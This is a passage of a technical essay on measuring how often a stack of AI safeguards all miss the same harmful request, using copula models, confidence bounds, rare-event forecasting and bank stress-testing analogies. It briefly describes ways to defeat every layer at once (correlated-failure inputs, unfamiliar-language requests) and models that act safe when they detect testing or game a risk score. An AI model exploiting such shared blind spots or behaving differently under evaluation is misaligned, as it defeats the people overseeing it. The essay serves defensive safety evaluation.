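In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion about the Gaussian copula. They turned medical exam questions into 8,366 true-or-false questions and gave them to 12 language models. They also tested 13 models on general knowledge and 12 on judging whether film reviews were positive.

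For each set, they calculated the tetrachoric correlation for every pair of models, fitted a Gaussian copula and used it to generate artificial errors. They then compared how many models were wrong at once in the real and artificial data. The distributions matched closely in all three sets, including for large numbers of simultaneous errors.

Chen describes this work as the closest to the 67-model study and says the two reach opposite conclusions. Both results may be right, because Turkmen and colleagues used about a dozen models and questions with two possible answers, while Chen found the largest gaps with many models and open-ended questions.

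The evidence from Turkmen and colleagues is also less precise about the tail. They show the match in bar charts, where even a twofold error in a rare outcome would be hard to see. They describe simultaneous errors on the film reviews as nearly absent, but each model was wrong on 4% to 9% of reviews, and the average correlation was 0.90. In a Gaussian copula with these values, two models would share roughly two thirds of their errors.

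Kohli's data on nine language models allow a rough check. A one-factor Gaussian model fitted to the language models' average error rate and average phi has a tetrachoric correlation of about 0.59. It predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 48 of the 1,000 items, close to the actual 51.

Turkmen and colleagues also calculate a limit on what voting can achieve. If every pair of models has correlation r and each model is wrong a share p of the time, with p below one half, then

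error rate of a very large group's best combined answer = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) / √r )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With the medical averages, p = 25.4% and r = 0.55, this is about 19%. A stack has no such limit in the Gaussian model, because a vote fails when about half the models are wrong, but a stack fails only when every layer misses. Chen's results cast doubt on this optimistic prediction for stacks.

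### Counting compared with fitted models

A developer might also want to know which dependence model best helps them choose safeguards that complement each other. In *CopRoute*, Kasa, Kasa and Gupta (2026) studied a similar choice among language models. They aimed to call as few models as possible for each question while keeping the chance that every model called was wrong below a target, such as 5%.

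Their main method uses counting instead of a copula. It starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model that correctly answers the most questions that all the models chosen so far got wrong. They compared this with orderings based on fitted dependence models, using ten datasets and pools of 11 to 500 models. The table shows how many more calls per question each alternative needed than counting, on average. Negative numbers mean the alternative needed fewer calls.

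| Ordering method | All pools | Pools of 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of question types | +0.42 | −0.65 |
| Student t copula | +1.77 | −0.68 |
| Gaussian copula | +1.97 | −0.09 |
| Ordinary error correlation | +6.25 | +0.98 |
| Random order | +7.78 | +4.19 |

The mixture assumes a few hidden types of question, with a separate error rate for each model on each type. It did best among the fitted models across all pools, perhaps because it can represent a group of questions that nearly every model gets wrong. The t copula did only slightly better than the Gaussian. Ordering by ordinary error correlation was little better than a random order overall, though it saved about 20 calls on one dataset and added 97 on another.

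These figures measure how well each method chooses models, not how accurately it predicts the joint error rate. A method could get the rate badly wrong and still rank the models well.

Kasa and colleagues also simulated groups like case C, in which every pair of models is independent but all three are wrong at once a quarter of the time. Counting significantly beat ordering by individual accuracy in three of 15 settings, while two methods that used only pairs never did. A Gaussian method did so in two settings, possibly by luck, because a Gaussian copula contains no information about dependence beyond pairs.

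Even direct counts are of limited use when joint errors are rare. Kasa and colleagues tried to improve their estimate of when to stop calling models by counting the questions that every chosen model had missed. In 187 comparisons, this correction reduced the number of calls in 21, increased it in 62 and made no difference in 104. They explain that the models in a large group rarely all miss the same question, so the correction was least reliable for large groups, where it mattered most.

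### From wrong answers to missed attacks

Chen, Turkmen and colleagues, and Kasa and colleagues all studied wrong answers to questions, not safeguards, so applying their results to a stack of safeguards is an inference. The three-layer example applies directly to safeguards because it is a mathematical fact about any yes-or-no outcomes.

Like the true-or-false tasks, most safeguards have two possible outputs, allow or block. But developers usually set safeguards to block only when confidence is fairly high, to avoid false refusals. An unfamiliar kind of attack could therefore get past every layer, whereas models that guess on an unfamiliar question will sometimes be right. Real stacks have far fewer than 67 layers, which should make the underestimate smaller, and they may combine different kinds of safeguard.

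Yang's four judges allow a rough test on real safeguards. Under the strict definition, a typical judge missed about 13% of dangerous actions, and a typical pair shared about half of those misses. When fitted to these averages, a one-factor Gaussian model predicts that all four judges would miss about 19 of the 560 actions, and the common-shock model predicts about 35. The actual number was 19. Pairwise data were therefore enough to predict this small group's joint misses, provided the developer chose the Gaussian model. The match could be partly luck, and nobody had tried to evade these judges.

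An attacker could make either model's prediction useless. In the five-layer example, if an attacker sends only inputs that cause the common shock, the joint miss rate rises from 1% to 100%.

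## How can the joint miss rate be bounded when joint misses are rare?

Two models of dependence can give the same estimates for every pair of layers but estimates for five layers together that differ 16-fold. To get a trustworthy figure for a whole stack, a developer therefore has to run harmful cases through all of it and count how many get through. For a good stack the count will often be zero, which limits how high the joint miss rate could be but doesn't show that it is zero.

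### Counting joint misses

Suppose the true joint miss rate is q, and a tester draws n harmful cases independently. The chance that the stack stops them all is (1 − q)^n. If q were high enough to make that chance less than 5%, a clean result would be a surprise, so the tester rules out those values. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The table shows how many cases a developer needs for each bound.

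| Upper bound on the joint miss rate | Cases needed with no joint misses | Cases needed with one joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million |

When there are some joint misses, the Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning. It runs from the lowest to the highest joint miss rate at which the observed count would still be plausible. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is about 3.7/n after a test with no joint misses. Yang's text-matching rules and the Opus judge shared seven misses out of 560, which gives an interval from 0.5% to 2.6%. This is consistent with the 1.4% that multiplication predicts, but also with a rate nearly twice as high.

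The lower limit on the joint miss rate can also be useful. Chen used the lower limit on how often all 67 language models failed together to cap the possible gain from any method of choosing among their answers. This cap can be calculated before anyone builds such a method. When a test finds no joint misses, the lower limit is always zero, a limitation that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses for rare harmful outputs.

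### What counts as an independent case?

These formulas assume that each case is drawn independently from the population the developer cares about. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search produced no breaches in 300 attempts against all seven layers on Llama-2, for which the rule of three would give a bound of 1%. But the 300 attempts were three runs on the same 100 behaviours. If a behaviour that produces no breach in one run tends to produce none in the others, the bound is closer to 3%, and it applies only to attacks from that search.

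Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, raises the possibility that a model behaves well because it has worked out that it is being tested. Every result would then depend on this one decision, and thousands of clean results might contain little more information than one.

The same case may also give different results on different tries, because language models choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A developer who tries each case once therefore measures the average chance of a joint miss per try, not the share of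 cases that can get through after repeated tries.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. On AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful prompts, a clean result multiplies the odds in favor of 0.5% over 1% by about 14, but it multiplies the odds in favor of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favor of the lower rate once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

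Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks are good enough for common harms, but that developers need other evidence for very rare ones. One option is to test the system with an attack that would nearly always succeed if the system were unsafe and nearly always fail if it were safe. If the attack has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe system and a 10% chance against a safe one, a single failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% example. These two probabilities are hard to know, and Kaur's values are illustrative.

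### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Developers often have test results for parts of a stack but not for the whole. The smallest single miss rate is an upper bound on the joint miss rate, and the smallest joint miss rate among pairs is a tighter one. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends using such bounds unless someone has shown that the safeguards fail independently.

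Combining all the rates can tighten the bounds further. In the opening section's example, three layers miss 1,000, 500 and 200 of 10,000 harmful requests. Suppose layers 1 and 2 share 300 misses, layers 1 and 3 share 120, and layers 2 and 3 share 110. Every request falls into one of eight patterns of catches and misses. The number of requests in each pattern is unknown, but the eight counts can't be negative, must add up to 10,000 and must match the six measured numbers. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under such conditions, can then find the fewest and the most requests that could get past all three layers.

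| Layers that miss | Fewest joint misses | Most joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 110 |
| Only 1 and 2 | 270 | 190 |
| Only 1 and 3 | 90 | 10 |
| Only 2 and 3 | 80 | 0 |
| Only 1 | 610 | 690 |
| Only 2 | 120 | 200 |
| Only 3 | 0 | 80 |
| None | 8,800 | 8,720 |

The upper end, 110, is the smallest pairwise count. The lower end, 30, comes from layer 3, which shares 120 misses with layer 1 and 110 with layer 2. These add up to 230, but layer 3 has only 200 misses, so all three layers must share at least 30. Without the pairwise counts, the range would have been zero to 200.

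If the developer ran all three layers on the same requests, they can count the joint misses directly and don't need the programme. It is useful when different teams tested different pairs of layers, or when one layer is too slow or expensive to run on every request. Each team's cases must then be a random sample of the same population.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a linear programme to certify chains of AI agents in which every agent must succeed. To allow for sampling error, it gives each measured rate a Clopper–Pearson interval instead of a fixed value. With ten rates, each interval can have a 0.5% chance of missing the true rate, which keeps the chance that at least one interval is wrong at or below 5%. The programme then searches all combinations of rates within the intervals.

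Four agents have four single rates, six pairwise rates and four rates for groups of three. In one dataset, adding the rates for groups of three to the other ten raised the guaranteed success rate from 24.6% to 41.2% and narrowed the range of possible values by 86%. The same programme can search for the highest possible rate at which every layer of a stack fails together.

Bounds like these can be useful even though they allow for the worst possible overlap, because real systems may come close to it. In their main experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks through pairs of agents. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed. If the two agents fail equally often, their joint failure rate is about 95% of the single-agent rate, close to the maximum of 100%.

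They also prove that fitting a model of dependence can make matters worse. Uncertainty about a fitted model's prediction is often expressed by refitting the model to random redraws of the data and reporting the spread of the results as an interval. As the data grow, the interval shrinks towards zero width, but any error from choosing the wrong model remains, so the interval eventually excludes the true value if the model is wrong. In the previous section's five-layer example, a developer with a million test cases would be almost certain of the Gaussian model's 0.06%, although the true rate is 1%.

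The linear programme also works for quantities with more than two possible values. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) cuts each uncertain quantity into slices, finds the best and worst outcome for every combination of slices, and uses the programme to distribute probability among the combinations.

### Testing one layer on another's misses

A joint miss has to get past the first layer, so the second layer can be tested on only the cases the first layer misses. Suppose the first layer misses 300 of 30,000 cases and the second layer catches all 300. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the second layer's miss rate for such cases. Multiplying this by the first layer's miss rate, also 1%, gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the joint miss rate. This doesn't assume the layers fail independently, because the second layer's miss rate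 is conditional on the first layer having missed.

Direct testing gives the same bound. No joint misses in 30,000 cases means a rate of at most 3/30,000, or 0.01%. The first layer caught the other 29,700 cases, so they couldn't have been joint misses, and running the second layer on them adds no information about the joint rate. Testing in stages therefore requires fewer runs of the second layer, which matters if that layer is a human reviewer, but it doesn't improve the bound.

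The bound improves only if the developer can generate new cases like the ones the first layer missed. If 30,000 new cases get past the first layer and the second layer catches all of them, the second layer's conditional miss rate is at most 0.01% and the joint miss rate is at most one in a million. Direct testing would need three million cases to establish the same joint bound.

The new cases must be a representative sample of what the first layer misses. For example, a program might generate 30,000 cases by rewording the 300 known misses. If one natural miss in 1,000 is of a kind that defeats the second layer, the 300 probably don't include one, and the rewordings may not either. The second layer could then catch all 30,000 cases without having been tested on the kind that defeats it.

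The bounds above also assume that the first layer's miss rate is exactly 1%. A developer who wants 95% confidence overall can allow each stage a 2.5% chance of error. The upper limits are then 1.12% for the first layer and 1.22% for the second layer on the original 300 misses. Their product, 0.014%, is slightly worse than the 0.01% bound from direct testing. With the 30,000 new cases, the bound becomes 1.4 in a million.

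Combining pessimistic limits can weaken a result much more when the samples are small. *R-BED* gives a hypothetical example in which 12 of 40 tests fail without a safeguard and 1 of 80 fails with it. These rates suggest that the safeguard removes 96% of failures, but dividing the upper limit for the rate with the safeguard by the lower limit for the rate without it supports a reduction of only 59%.

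### Generating cases near known failures

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) automates testing in stages to estimate how often random prompts make a model write excessively long or repetitive answers. The method starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the most extreme answers. It makes small random changes to these to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that makes the answer less extreme than those of all the 100 kept, and then repeats the process. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

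After three such rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23.3% of the prompts in the resulting set produced answers of at least 6,000 tokens (word fragments). The estimated overall rate of such answers is therefore 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 0.023%. The estimate used 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

In each of four settings where Eshra and colleagues could check the method against direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. They found that changing the small model that defines the random prompts could change the estimate a hundredfold, so the estimates aren't rates for real users.

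To use this method on a stack, a developer would need a score for how close a case came to getting past every layer. One candidate is the highest of the layers' suspicion scores, each measured relative to that layer's threshold, because a joint miss occurs only when the highest score is below its threshold. The layers would have to return scores rather than verdicts.

Importance sampling also concentrates tests where failures are likely, but then corrects the estimate for that concentration. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They sampled from that version and weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version gives an answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as one thousandth.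 This let them estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, though it requires access to the model's weights. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar correction to inputs, using early failures to choose which kinds to test more heavily.

Concentrated sampling is good for estimating the failures it can find, but less suited to proving that there are no others. Suppose 1% of harmful requests belong to a category that looks dangerous, and 3,000 tests from that category with no misses show that the stack misses at most 0.1% of it. That category then contributes at most 0.001% to the joint miss rate. But the other 99% of requests could also contain joint misses, and the developer can only rule that out by testing them. Testing on the first layer's misses avoids this problem, because a request that the first layer stops can't be a joint miss.

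### Bounds with a common cause

If a developer can name the conditions that might defeat every layer at once, a bound can treat them separately. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed control system for generative AI, does this for m detectors. Let γ (gamma) be the highest plausible probability of a common cause. When it is absent, assume that the detectors fail independently and that detector j misses at most a share ε_j of cases. Then

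joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × ε_m

The first term covers the worst case, in which every detector fails whenever the common cause is present. With γ at 0.1% and detectors that miss 10%, 5% and 2%, the bound is 0.11%. Adding a fourth detector that misses 1% lowers it to 0.1001%. Adding more detectors or improving the existing ones can't bring the certified joint rate below 0.1%. That requires reducing γ, for instance by choosing detectors that don't share training data or a base model. The true joint rate may be lower, because some detectors might still work when the common cause is present, but the developer couldn't certify that from these assumptions.

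This floor resembles the ones in the beta-factor and common-shock models, but Eslamimehr uses it as a limit on what anyone can prove. Its weakness is that any value for γ also needs evidence. If testers have seen no common-cause failures in n cases, the rule of three bounds γ at 3/n, so certifying a joint miss rate of one in a million still takes about three million cases. The formula also assumes that the safeguards fail independently whenever the common cause is absent, and ordinary variation in the difficulty of cases would violate that assumption.

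Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, a proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots, deals with dependence by assuming a value for it. The calculation concerns attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation. Patil uses the literature to estimate that they get past four of the layers 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of the time, which multiplies to 0.045%. To allow for correlation, Patil chooses a number ρ between 0 and 1 and uses

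joint miss rate = (product of the miss rates)^(1−ρ) × (worst layer's miss rate)^ρ

| Assumed ρ | Joint miss rate that Patil reports | Joint miss rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| 1 | not given | 30% |

The reported figures don't match the formula, and the 8.2% is impossible because a joint miss rate can't exceed the best layer's 5%. The formula also exceeds that limit when ρ is close to 1. Using the best layer's rate in place of the worst layer's would fix that, but ρ would still be a guess, because it isn't phi or any other correlation that a tester could measure. Patil calls the formula a heuristic.

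Patil also simulated four of the layers, but not the human reviewers, on which the calculation relies most. The simulated layers caught all of the gradually escalating attacks but only 72.9% of adversarial scenarios overall. Counting misses this way is more informative than varying ρ, and it shows how much the miss rate depends on the kind of attack.

Eslamimehr's bound and Patil's formula both rely on a number that describes dependence, but only γ is the probability of an event, so testers can look for that event and a critic can dispute its probability.

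### Extrapolating from scores

A test in which nothing gets through may still contain near misses. Extreme value theory is a way to estimate the worst case from the pattern of those near misses. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to language models. For each query they measured p, the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They took the ten highest scores in a test set and fitted a straight line:

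log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line predicts the highest score in a much larger set of queries. Suppose one query in 100 scores above −1.5, which corresponds to a p of 1.1%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.2, which corresponds to 3.6%. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.3 to the highest expected score, so the line predicts that one query in 100,000 will score above −0.6 and produce the harmful answer at least 16% of the time.

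To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

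Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term, with an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test set contains the same kinds of queries as deployment. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the kinds of queries change or attackers adapt.

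Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast's error into parts to examine what happens when these assumptions fail. Chance variation among the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. A tail that curves away from the line can make it too high or too low. If deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test set lacks, the forecast is too low, possibly far too low, because the line describes only the common kinds.

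On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model until the forecast fits. In a game where users try to extract a password, retraining reduced the squared error about 60-fold and also made the worst prompts less dangerous. They caution that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, so developers should check it with measures that the training didn't use.

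Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts from their own estimates of p. But they randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test set and the set they were predicting, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both. This should make the two sets unusually similar. Similarity matters because rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In their data, the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request and a 19% chance for a rewording of it.

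These studies concern single models. A developer could forecast for a stack by scoring each case on how close it came to passing every layer, but would then be assuming that the straight line also accounts for the dependence between layers. The line can't predict a rare kind of input that defeats every layer at once. A forecast of joint misses at the scale of deployment therefore gives the developer good reason to act, but a reassuring forecast is much weaker evidence.

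### Finding shared errors without labels

All the methods so far require someone to know which cases are harmful. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give a lower bound on shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They show two models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as a claim that 61 is less than 72 and the opposite claim that it is greater. A model that accepts both contradicts itself and must be wrong about one. If both models accept both statements, they have accepted the same false statement, even if nobody knows which one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the lower bound, called the consistency floor.

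In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten, so the true rate of shared error is 10%. They also both accept the true statement in six of those ten pairs, which gives a floor of 6%. In the other four, both models reject the true statement, and without labels this looks the same as two correct answers. The researchers prove that no method can raise the floor from unlabelled verdicts without further assumptions.

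They tested 15 open models on several datasets. They adjusted for some models' tendency to say yes, which often leads to contradictions. The floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the false statements that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. With probes on the models' activations instead of their answers, the range was 5% to 77%. Probes trained on both statements of each pair rarely contradict themselves, so this check misses most of their remaining shared errors.

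For safeguards, a developer could ask two monitors whether an action is safe and, separately, whether it is unsafe, then count how often both answer yes to both questions. A high count would show that the monitors share errors, even on unlabelled live traffic, but a low count would not rule out shared errors. Without labels, the only upper limit on shared error is the rate at which both models accept the same statement, whether true or false. That rate was typically 71% to 94% for models' answers, when the actual rate of shared error was 2% to 33%.

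### From raw counts to a range

In this invented example, a developer runs 3,000 independently drawn harmful requests through an input filter, a guard classifier and a probe. Each layer misses 30 requests. Each pair of layers has four misses in common, and no request gets past all three.

The developer should reject an estimate that assumes the layers are independent, because each pair shared four misses and independent layers would share only 0.3 on average. With each layer missing 1% of requests, that estimate would be one joint miss in a million requests. The single miss rates are uncertain, and intervals wide enough to cover all three with 95% confidence run from about 0.6% to 1.5%, which would put the joint rate between 0.2 and 3.6 in a million.

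A one-factor Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.51 reproduces the four shared misses per pair and predicts that 390 requests in a million get past all three layers. Only 12 requests got past exactly two layers, and a 95% interval for that count runs from about 6 to 21. Refitting the model at each end of that interval gives a range of about 110 to 1,000 in a million. The common-shock model fits the pairs equally well and predicts 1,260 in a million. Under that model, this test would have produced almost four joint misses on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%, so this is evidence against the model.

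The last three rows of the table assume no model of dependence. They differ in which counts the developer has.

| Basis of the estimate | Best estimate, per million | 95% range or bound, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 0.2 to 3.6 |
| One-factor Gaussian model fitted to pairs | 390 | 110 to 1,000 |
| One layer's misses only | none | 0 to about 13,500 |
| One pair's shared misses only | none | 0 to about 3,000 |
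| All three layers run on the same requests | none | 0 to 1,000 |

The developer can report that at most 0.1% of requests of this kind get past the stack, and that the rate is probably hundreds of times higher than the product of the layers' individual miss rates. None of the rows applies to an attacker who searches for inputs that get past all three layers.

The developer could lower the bound without testing millions of requests by concentrating on requests that get past both the filter and the classifier. Suppose the team generates 3,000 more of these, and the probe stops every one. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each bound, at most 0.34% of requests get past the first two layers and the probe misses at most 0.12% of those, so the joint miss rate is at most about 4 in a million. But the team has only four real examples to model the new requests on. If a fifth kind of request beats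 the filter and the classifier, and the probe misses it too, the 3,000 extra tests would probably not include it.

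## What can stress tests and model-risk rules add?

If no harmful request gets past a stack of safeguards in a test, that result covers only the kinds of request tested. Banks have a similar problem when their records cover only good years. In response, US bank supervisors encourage banks to have independent experts challenge their models, and require the largest banks to calculate what they would lose in a severe recession.

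### Model risk

The 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), from two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, defines model risk as the potential for harm when people act on model outputs that are wrong or misused. Even a sound model can cause losses if a bank uses it in conditions it wasn't designed for. Multiplying miss rates is sound when safeguards fail independently, so a developer who does it for safeguards whose failures are correlated is misusing a model in this sense.

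The guidance calls for "effective challenge", in which informed people criticise a model and get it changed. They need a reason to look for problems, the competence to find them and enough influence to make others act. Validators should therefore generally not be the people who built the model or use it. Competence alone wasn't enough before the credit crisis, when banks kept using the Gaussian copula although modellers knew it had weaknesses.

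Another requirement is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. Yang's results allow a simple version. Multiplication predicts about six shared misses for the judges Opus and Haiku, and chance would normally keep the count between about two and 11. They shared 29, so multiplication fails the test. It passes for Opus and the text-matching rules, predicting eight shared misses when there were seven, but a pass based on so few misses is weak evidence. The guidance also advises banks to check whether a model's failures cluster. A developer could check whether the joint misses all involve one kind of request, even when their total is no higher than expected.

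The part of the guidance most relevant to joint misses concerns aggregate risk, for which it gives no formula. Under the guidance, banks should consider their models together as well as one at a time, because several models may rely on the same data, assumptions or methods and go wrong at once.

### The guidance now in force

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the description of aggregate risk almost word for word but is looser in other respects. It lets the timing of model reviews vary, whereas SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from the new guidance, and they expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

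SR 26-2 applies to some AI models, such as a conventional classifier that a bank has trained to detect fraud. It excludes generative AI (models that produce text or other content) and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. It also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank used Yang's five gates, the guidance would cover none of them, because one is a set of fixed rules and the other four are generative models.

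According to KPMG, the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones. The OCC has given its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use these models, as Newsroom America reported on 4 November 2026. The framework, OCC (2026), refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term. It links the strength of controls to the harm a failure could cause, so a simple agent that can start payments may need more oversight than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

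The OCC framework says banks should manage AI's contribution to their existing risks, but specifies that it doesn't imply any requirement to aggregate AI risk. US supervisors therefore advise banks to consider weaknesses shared among their conventional models, but give no equivalent advice for generative models.

### Stress testing

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a given scenario, such as a deep recession. It doesn't assign the scenario a probability.

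In the ten-loan example from the section on finance, an analyst whose records covered only good years put the senior tranche's chance of losing money at about 0.015%. A stress test that assumes a bad year puts that chance at 18%. To run the test, the analyst has to estimate how many loans would default in a bad year, using an earlier crisis or judgement, but doesn't have to know how often bad years occur.

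Developers of safeguards have an advantage here because they can create many of the scenarios. For example, they can translate harmful requests into an unfamiliar language and count how many get past the whole stack. If 8% do, the joint miss rate for those requests is 8%. The overall rate also depends on how often such requests arrive, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can use that language every time and face the 8% rate.

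### The record of bank stress tests

In spring 2009, US supervisors tested the 19 largest American banks and published the results for each. Ten of the banks had to raise a total of about $75 billion. Investors supplied much of the money, and many economists credit the test with helping to restore confidence. But the government had promised to provide any capital the banks couldn't raise, so the test wasn't the only reason investors had to feel reassured.

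European tests did worse. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed in July 2010. Four months later, Ireland sought an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, passed in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. Neither test included a default by a euro-area government. Both measured whether banks had enough capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that it couldn't renew its short-term borrowing.

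Real events have also been worse than the scenarios. In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a "severely adverse" scenario in which US unemployment peaked at 10%. Actual unemployment reached almost 15% that April, as the pandemic closed businesses. Large banks stayed solvent, but the government was supporting their borrowers, so the banks' solvency is only modest evidence that the tests had made them strong enough.

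A stress-test scenario can be severe and still test the wrong risk. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios in the preceding years had included low or falling rates. The bank wasn't yet subject to the stress test, but those scenarios wouldn't have revealed its main weakness anyway.

Critics also worry that a bank that knows the test scenario can move into assets that do well in it without becoming safer in others. If many banks do this, they end up with similar assets and become more likely to fail together. Safeguards could also become more likely to fail together if every developer tuned them to the same public stress cases. Good results on familiar test cases may not carry over to others, as Liu found with one prompt-injection detector.

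### Starting from the failure

An ordinary stress test can't include a scenario that nobody has thought of. A reverse stress test reduces this problem by having a bank assume that its business has collapsed and work backwards to find events that could have caused this. British regulators made the exercise compulsory for banks after the financial crisis.

For a stack of safeguards, the failure is a harmful answer that reaches the user. The output classifier must have passed the answer, the model must have produced it instead of refusing, and the input filter must have let the request in. The tester lists the possible causes of each miss and looks for causes that appear on more than one list.

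Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who used a separate trick for each classifier. A single cause that defeats both would be more dangerous, because the attacker would have less to discover. Red teams (people hired to attack a system) already work towards a known failure. A reverse stress test also checks whether one condition would have been enough to cause that failure.

### The Basel formula

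Basel II, a set of international rules on bank capital from 2004, turns the one-factor model into a stress calculation. The bank supplies p, the average probability that a borrower defaults within a year. The formula converts this into the probability of default when the shared factor, which represents the economy, takes a value so bad that the model expects anything worse only once in 1,000 years:

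stressed probability = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−R) )

R is the correlation, Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This is the earlier formula for p(F) with F set to −3.09.

With p = 1% and R = 0.2, the stressed probability is about 15%. Suppose a bank lends $1 million and would lose half of it in a default. Its expected loss is $5,000, and its stressed loss is about $73,000. The bank covers the expected loss out of ordinary income and reserves, and the rules require it to hold capital for the rest of the stressed loss, about $68,000 before adjusting for the length of the loan.

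The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains why the rules use only one shared factor. The committee wanted the capital for each loan to depend on that loan alone, so that banks and supervisors in many countries could apply the rule. Essentially only a one-factor model has this property, and only for banks with many small loans, whose individual risks average out. The committee says it chose the model for this reason, not because it preferred it to other models. Banks must also run separate credit stress tests to support the calculation.

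We can apply the same formula to two safeguards that each miss 1% of harmful requests. The last column gives their joint miss rate averaged over all conditions, for comparison.

| Correlation | Each layer misses in bad conditions | Both miss in bad conditions | Both miss on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 5.0% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 18% | 0.13% |

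Multiplying the ordinary miss rates gives 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.2, the joint miss rate in bad conditions is about 200 times higher than that.

A developer can also start from a failure and use the model to estimate the probability of conditions that would cause it. Suppose the developer defines failure as 10% of harmful requests getting past both layers. Each layer would then have to miss about 32%. In the model, the probability of conditions that bad is about one in 90,000 with a correlation of 0.2 and about one in 400 with a correlation of 0.5. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of the correlation to learn much from these probabilities.

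### What the formula leaves out

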